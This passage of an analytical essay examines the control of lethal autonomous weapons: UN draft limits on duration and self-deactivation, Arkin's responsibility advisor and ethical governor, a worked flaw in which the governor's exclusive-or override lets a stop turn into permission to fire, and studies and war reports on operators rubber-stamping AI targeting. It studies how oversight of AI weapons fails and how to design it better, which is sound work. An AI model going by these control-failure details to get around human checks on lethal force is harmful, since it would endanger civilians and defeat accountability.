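Time limits on autonomous weapons have had support among governments for several years. The UN expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft from December, calls on states to restrict target types, duration, area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself. It also says the weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, which would stop the bridge robot from extending its own deadline.

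The draft also has a provision for ending a mission early, under which states should make sure that people can deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. The "or" weakens this considerably. A weapon that switches itself off after two days could comply even if nobody could recall it on the first day. A weapon that shuts down only on command could also comply, though it would stay armed if the link failed. The landmine protocol, by contrast, requires both a main mechanism and a backup. The draft has no time limits comparable to the protocol's 30 and 120 days, and it would be hard to find one limit that suited both a missile interceptor and a robot that guards a bridge for a month.

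The December draft would have kept these weapons within a defined perimeter and limited their targets to "military objects", which the ICRC describes as military objectives by nature. The July 2026 draft left out the limit on targets. The ICRC objected but still urged governments to accept the remaining text as a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027.

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript, but governments disagreed about what it committed them to. Turkey stated its understanding that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use (United Nations). On that reading, Reyes could authorize the robot at 14:00 and have no duty to review the authorization before 20:00.

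Russia and the United States had opposed new binding rules throughout, arguing that existing law is enough (Al-Monitor (2026)). At the CCW's review conference in November, the treaty's 128 parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*) and settled for more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States, and says the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. For now, a state that wants its robots' authorizations to expire has to write that into its own rules, and it can choose the number of hours.

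## Who answers for an authorization, and who can override it?

Suppose the bridge robot destroys a carrier under Major Reyes's order, and the people inside turn out to be civilians. Her name is in the authorization record, but a clerk entered the order, an engineer wrote the recognition software, and an operator sent the robot out. Arkin thinks that requiring an obligation for every attack makes it easier to establish who is responsible. His team built a program that records the operator's acceptance of each obligation before a mission.

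### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues call this program the responsibility advisor. It takes the operator through five steps.

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their latest training, and a server checks whether they are authorized.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a superior officer has approved.
3. The program shows the mission's obligations one at a time in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator must accept each one.
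4. The program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator must accept these too.
5. The operator types their name to take final responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

The operator does not review the unchanged prohibitions, because training is supposed to have covered them. For obligations, the design requires more than a click. The operator should see explanations of why military necessity is present, how the robot will identify combatants, and how it will keep its response proportionate, along with ethicists' opinions of similar past missions.

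Arkin and colleagues hold the operator responsible, along with whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates those rules into code. Only military personnel may run the system, because civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

In the team's small published test of the advisor, an experimenter played a new user who logged on and tried to set up two missions. In the cemetery scenario, the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to fire on enemy targets and the prohibition on firing near cultural property. The other mission came from a video in which a helicopter crew shoots three insurgents planting a bomb, and the pilot is then told to kill the one who is only wounded. For this mission, the advisor displayed the user's duties toward prisoners and under the law of war.

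The test confirmed that the right text appeared on the screen, but it did not measure whether real operators would understand it or behave better after reading it. Arkin and colleagues wrote that further experiments would compare advised users with unadvised ones.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, later tested a different ethical advisor on 62 US military cadets, who worked for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma that required weighing soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer. When it then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot influenced the cadets about as much as the human did.

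The study had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again. But the result gives some reason to worry that whoever selects the ethicists' opinions in Arkin's advisor might influence what the operator accepts.

### Overriding the governor

Arkin's team also considered what should happen when a person disagrees with the governor. They follow the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thinks people may override the law of war only in the face of an imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. The robot must always obey the law, so only people may override it.

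In the published design, the operator's override signal reverses the governor's decision.

| Governor's permission-to-fire | Override signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False | Off | Robot cannot fire |
| False | On | Robot can fire |
| True | Off | Robot can fire |
| True | On | Robot cannot fire |

Logicians call this function exclusive or. The result is true when exactly one of the two inputs is true.

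To enable fire, two authorized people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each send a coded message in the correct order. The operator must also read and check off every prohibition that the attack may violate. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. One operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading anything.

When an operator overrides the robot to enable fire, Arkin and colleagues regard it as an extension of the soldier rather than as autonomous, and say its operators must accept all responsibility for what it does. They generally advise against such overrides and suggest that it may be wise to leave them out of the design.

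The two-person rule is easy to avoid when the only obstacle is a missing obligation. If Reyes wanted the robot to attack an ordinary enemy carrier during the mission, she and the operator would both have to send messages, even though the attack would be legal. If she had added an order before the mission to attack all enemy carriers, the operator could have accepted it with one click. An officer who expects to need flexibility therefore has a reason to write broad obligations.

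### How a stop can become permission to fire

A stop can later enable an attack because one signal serves both purposes. Suppose that at 19:58 the operator sees civilians walking up to carrier 17 and stops the attack. Reyes's authorization expires at 20:00.

| Time | Governor's permission-to-fire | Override signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:57 | True | Off | Robot can fire |
| 19:58, operator stops the attack | True | On | Robot cannot fire |
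| 20:00, authorization expires | False | On | Robot can fire |

Nobody has touched the console since 19:58, and the civilians may still be beside the carrier. The governor has correctly withdrawn its permission, but the override signal reverses that decision.

Other events could have the same effect. If the carrier's crew surrendered at 19:59, a prohibition would apply, the governor would refuse permission, and the signal would turn the refusal into permission. After a stop, the design shows the operator the obligations that the robot is neglecting and lets the operator remove any or all of them. An operator who removed the order to attack carrier 17 as a precaution would make the governor's answer false and so allow the robot to fire.

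If the override signal applies to the whole robot, a stop that the operator meant for carrier 17 could also permit an attack on a farmer's truck that the governor would have refused.

All of this assumes that the signal stays on and that the controller still proposes an attack. Arkin and colleagues do not specify how long the signal lasts. If it switched off after each decision, a stop could not turn into permission, but the stop would cover only one decision. The governor would approve the attack on carrier 17 again in the next cycle, while the civilians were still there.

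Some of the safeguards could prevent this, depending on how engineers built them.

- The two-person rule would work if the program demanded both messages whenever the final result changed from "cannot fire" to "can fire". It would fail if the program checked only when someone sent an override, because a stop needs one person.
- Arkin and colleagues advise a "two-trigger" procedure, in which the system warns an operator of any violations and requires a second confirmation before firing. This would work if it applied to every shot during an override, but they describe it for an operator who is directly controlling the weapon.
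- A separate hardware timer on the firing circuit would disarm the robot at 20:00, whatever the software calculated. It would not protect a crew that surrendered at 19:59.

Adding more prohibitions to the governor would not help, because the override signal would reverse those refusals too.

### Separate signals

A safer design would give the operator one signal to stop an attack and another to enable it:

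may fire = not stopped and not forbidden and (obligated or enabled)

Any operator can set "stopped", and it stays on until an authorized person deliberately clears it. "Enabled" requires two people, applies to one particular attack, and expires. When Reyes's authorization ends at 20:00, "obligated" becomes false, but the robot still cannot fire because "stopped" is true.

An engineer can check every case of the firing rule, because its four true-or-false inputs have only 16 combinations. The robot may fire in only three of them, and in all three nobody has stopped the attack and no prohibition applies. Engineers would still have to make sure that a stop order reaches the robot, or that the authorization expires unless renewed, in case the radio fails.

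In this design, "enabled" can replace a missing obligation but cannot lift a prohibition. If an enemy carrier began machine-gunning refugees at the ford and no order covered it, two officers could let the robot fire, but they could not make it kill a crew that had surrendered. A state that wanted to use Walzer's exception for catastrophes would need another weapon, which seems an acceptable drawback of removing that option from the robot's controls.

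### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in his article "Killer Robots" that it is unethical to use fully autonomous weapons. He reasons that someone must be responsible if a weapon commits a war crime, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible when the weapon is fully autonomous. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a survey study, uses a version of his example in which a general sends an aircraft with an AI pilot to attack a factory, and the aircraft instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Blaming the general seems unfair because he only ordered an attack on the factory, but if nobody is to blame, the dead soldiers have been wronged again.

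Arkin and colleagues answer that people can explicitly accept responsibility at each stage, starting with the obligations. This would help investigators in Sparrow's example. No obligation covered the surrendering soldiers, so either the aircraft mistook them for something else, its software failed, or somebody had written a much broader rule. Each possibility would direct investigators to different people. But an engineer whose software failed to recognize the surrender might have done careful work on a hard problem. The records would show who contributed to the deaths without establishing that anyone deserved blame.

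It is easier to hold people responsible for a risk they knowingly accepted. In the month at the bridge, 3 of the 100 boats the robot attacked were fishing boats. If tests had predicted that rate and the advisor had displayed it beside the order, the operator and the commander would have accepted a known danger to fishermen. If the screen showed only "Destroy enemy boats", they could plausibly say they had not agreed to that danger.

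Another reply, from *Command Responsibility* (2021), is that commanders do not directly control each engagement by their soldiers either. Their responsibility rests on broader control of operations and on making their forces follow the law. This weakens the claim that a commander must control every shot to answer for it. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a robot, a soldier who commits a war crime can also stand trial.

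In civil law, unpredictability is a weaker excuse than Sparrow's argument implies. Blycha and colleagues note that courts ask whether people could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. If everyone knows that autonomous systems sometimes act unexpectedly, a person who deploys one cannot escape liability by claiming that a particular action was a surprise. Criminal courts usually require more, such as intent or knowledge, so this reasoning would support compensation for the fishermen's families more readily than a conviction. Blycha and colleagues also warn that proof of technical authorization does not establish who is legally responsible or whether the authority was valid.

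In 2004, Andreas Matthias wrote about a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn, since their operators can no longer predict what they will do. Arkin's team responded by keeping opaque machine learning out of the ethical components and showing operators any changes to the rules before a mission. That addresses this concern for the rules, but a modern robot would probably use a learned classifier to identify enemy boats. An operator could read every rule and still be unable to predict the classifier's mistakes.

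Sparrow later qualified his position in *Robots and respect*, which accepts that the case for treating autonomous weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed, but finds it strong enough to support a ban. Deveraux (2026) finds a gap in US military policy on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and proposes a framework that holds operators accountable for the missions they authorize.

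### Approving without thinking

An operator who has accepted the same obligations on 50 missions may stop reading them. The advisor would still record each acceptance, making the operator look responsible for judgments they had not made.

Recent evidence on whether people approve a machine's suggestions too readily is mixed. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets had a few seconds to identify each aircraft they saw as friendly or hostile. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. For trials where the advice was wrong, the rates estimated by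 the statistical model were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that training may reduce overreliance on AI. But the cadets judged only ten aircraft each, and they had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The cadets' procedure is better, and Arkin's advisor could copy it by having operators describe what the robot may attack before showing them the obligations.

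In an earlier pair of experiments, random AI advice about whether to kill reduced people's accuracy by about 20% (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*). Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than after identifying someone as an enemy.

People also feel less responsible when they have no real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software offered them six, four, two or one of the possible actions, always including the right one until the last round, when every action led to a crash. People with only one action made better decisions but felt less responsible for the crash. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

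Faas and colleagues warn designers against "pseudo-choices", which look like decisions but offer no useful alternative. Arkin's acceptance screen comes close to this if an operator can only accept an obligation or abandon the mission. Reyes's operator should be able to propose a narrower order, or switch one off and keep the rest. However, people can feel responsible without being responsible, and nobody in the experiment was deciding whether to kill.

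In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI targeting software (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Officers supposedly reviewed every target before a strike, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The attackers struck an average of one target every 86 seconds. Many officers could work at once, so this average does not show how long each review took, but a former US official told O'Connor that the time for review was exceedingly short.

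Reports conflict about Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong up to 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of decisions taking only seconds were probably incorrect, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If they are right, the more important approval came earlier, when commanders decided how much uncertainty to tolerate. Arkin's advisor would capture that decision only if an obligation displayed the confidence threshold.

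Careful reviewers can also fail if they rely on the same bad data as the machine. After the strike on the school in Minab, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. The Decoder reported that the military had missed a note saying one of its targets was a school. An independent check against a current map could have helped in a way that another minute with the same file might not have. Keating reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

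### Who writes the rules

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that effective control is impossible in Arkin's proposed design because the robot's designer and operator have a conflict of interest. Arkin likens the control on a robot to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which worked because the engine's owner wanted a steady speed. An army that puts a governor on its robots also wants to win, and the governor may get in the way. Matthias calls the metaphor misleading and dangerous partly for this reason.

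The obligations are especially vulnerable to this conflict. Changing a permanent prohibition requires two keys, but the army writes new obligations for every mission, and the operator who accepts them works for the same army.

The objection would also apply to human soldiers, whose rules of engagement come from their own side. Armies do sometimes restrain themselves, because they need discipline and allies and because many officers take the law seriously, so "impossible" is too strong. But a human soldier can refuse or report a bad order, and *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* faults the governor for overlooking this role of conscience and dissent. Arkin and colleagues insist that a robot should refuse an unethical order, but it can refuse only on grounds that somebody has loaded into it. An operator may refuse to accept an obligation, but the army can then assign a more willing operator.

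The military that authorizes a strike usually also investigates it. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the survivor said he and the two friends killed in the attack were laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. After the strike on the school in Minab, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. Nearly nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

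In the Syrian case, the military knew which commander had called in the attack, so recording who accepted an obligation would have added little. No outside body had the power to see the records and act on them. Arkin's design partly addresses this by reporting overrides to international authorities, but it does not report ordinary attacks made under an accepted obligation. A state could extend the rule by sending a sealed copy of every authorization to a court or an inspector outside the chain of command, with the names of anyone who had refused to accept it.
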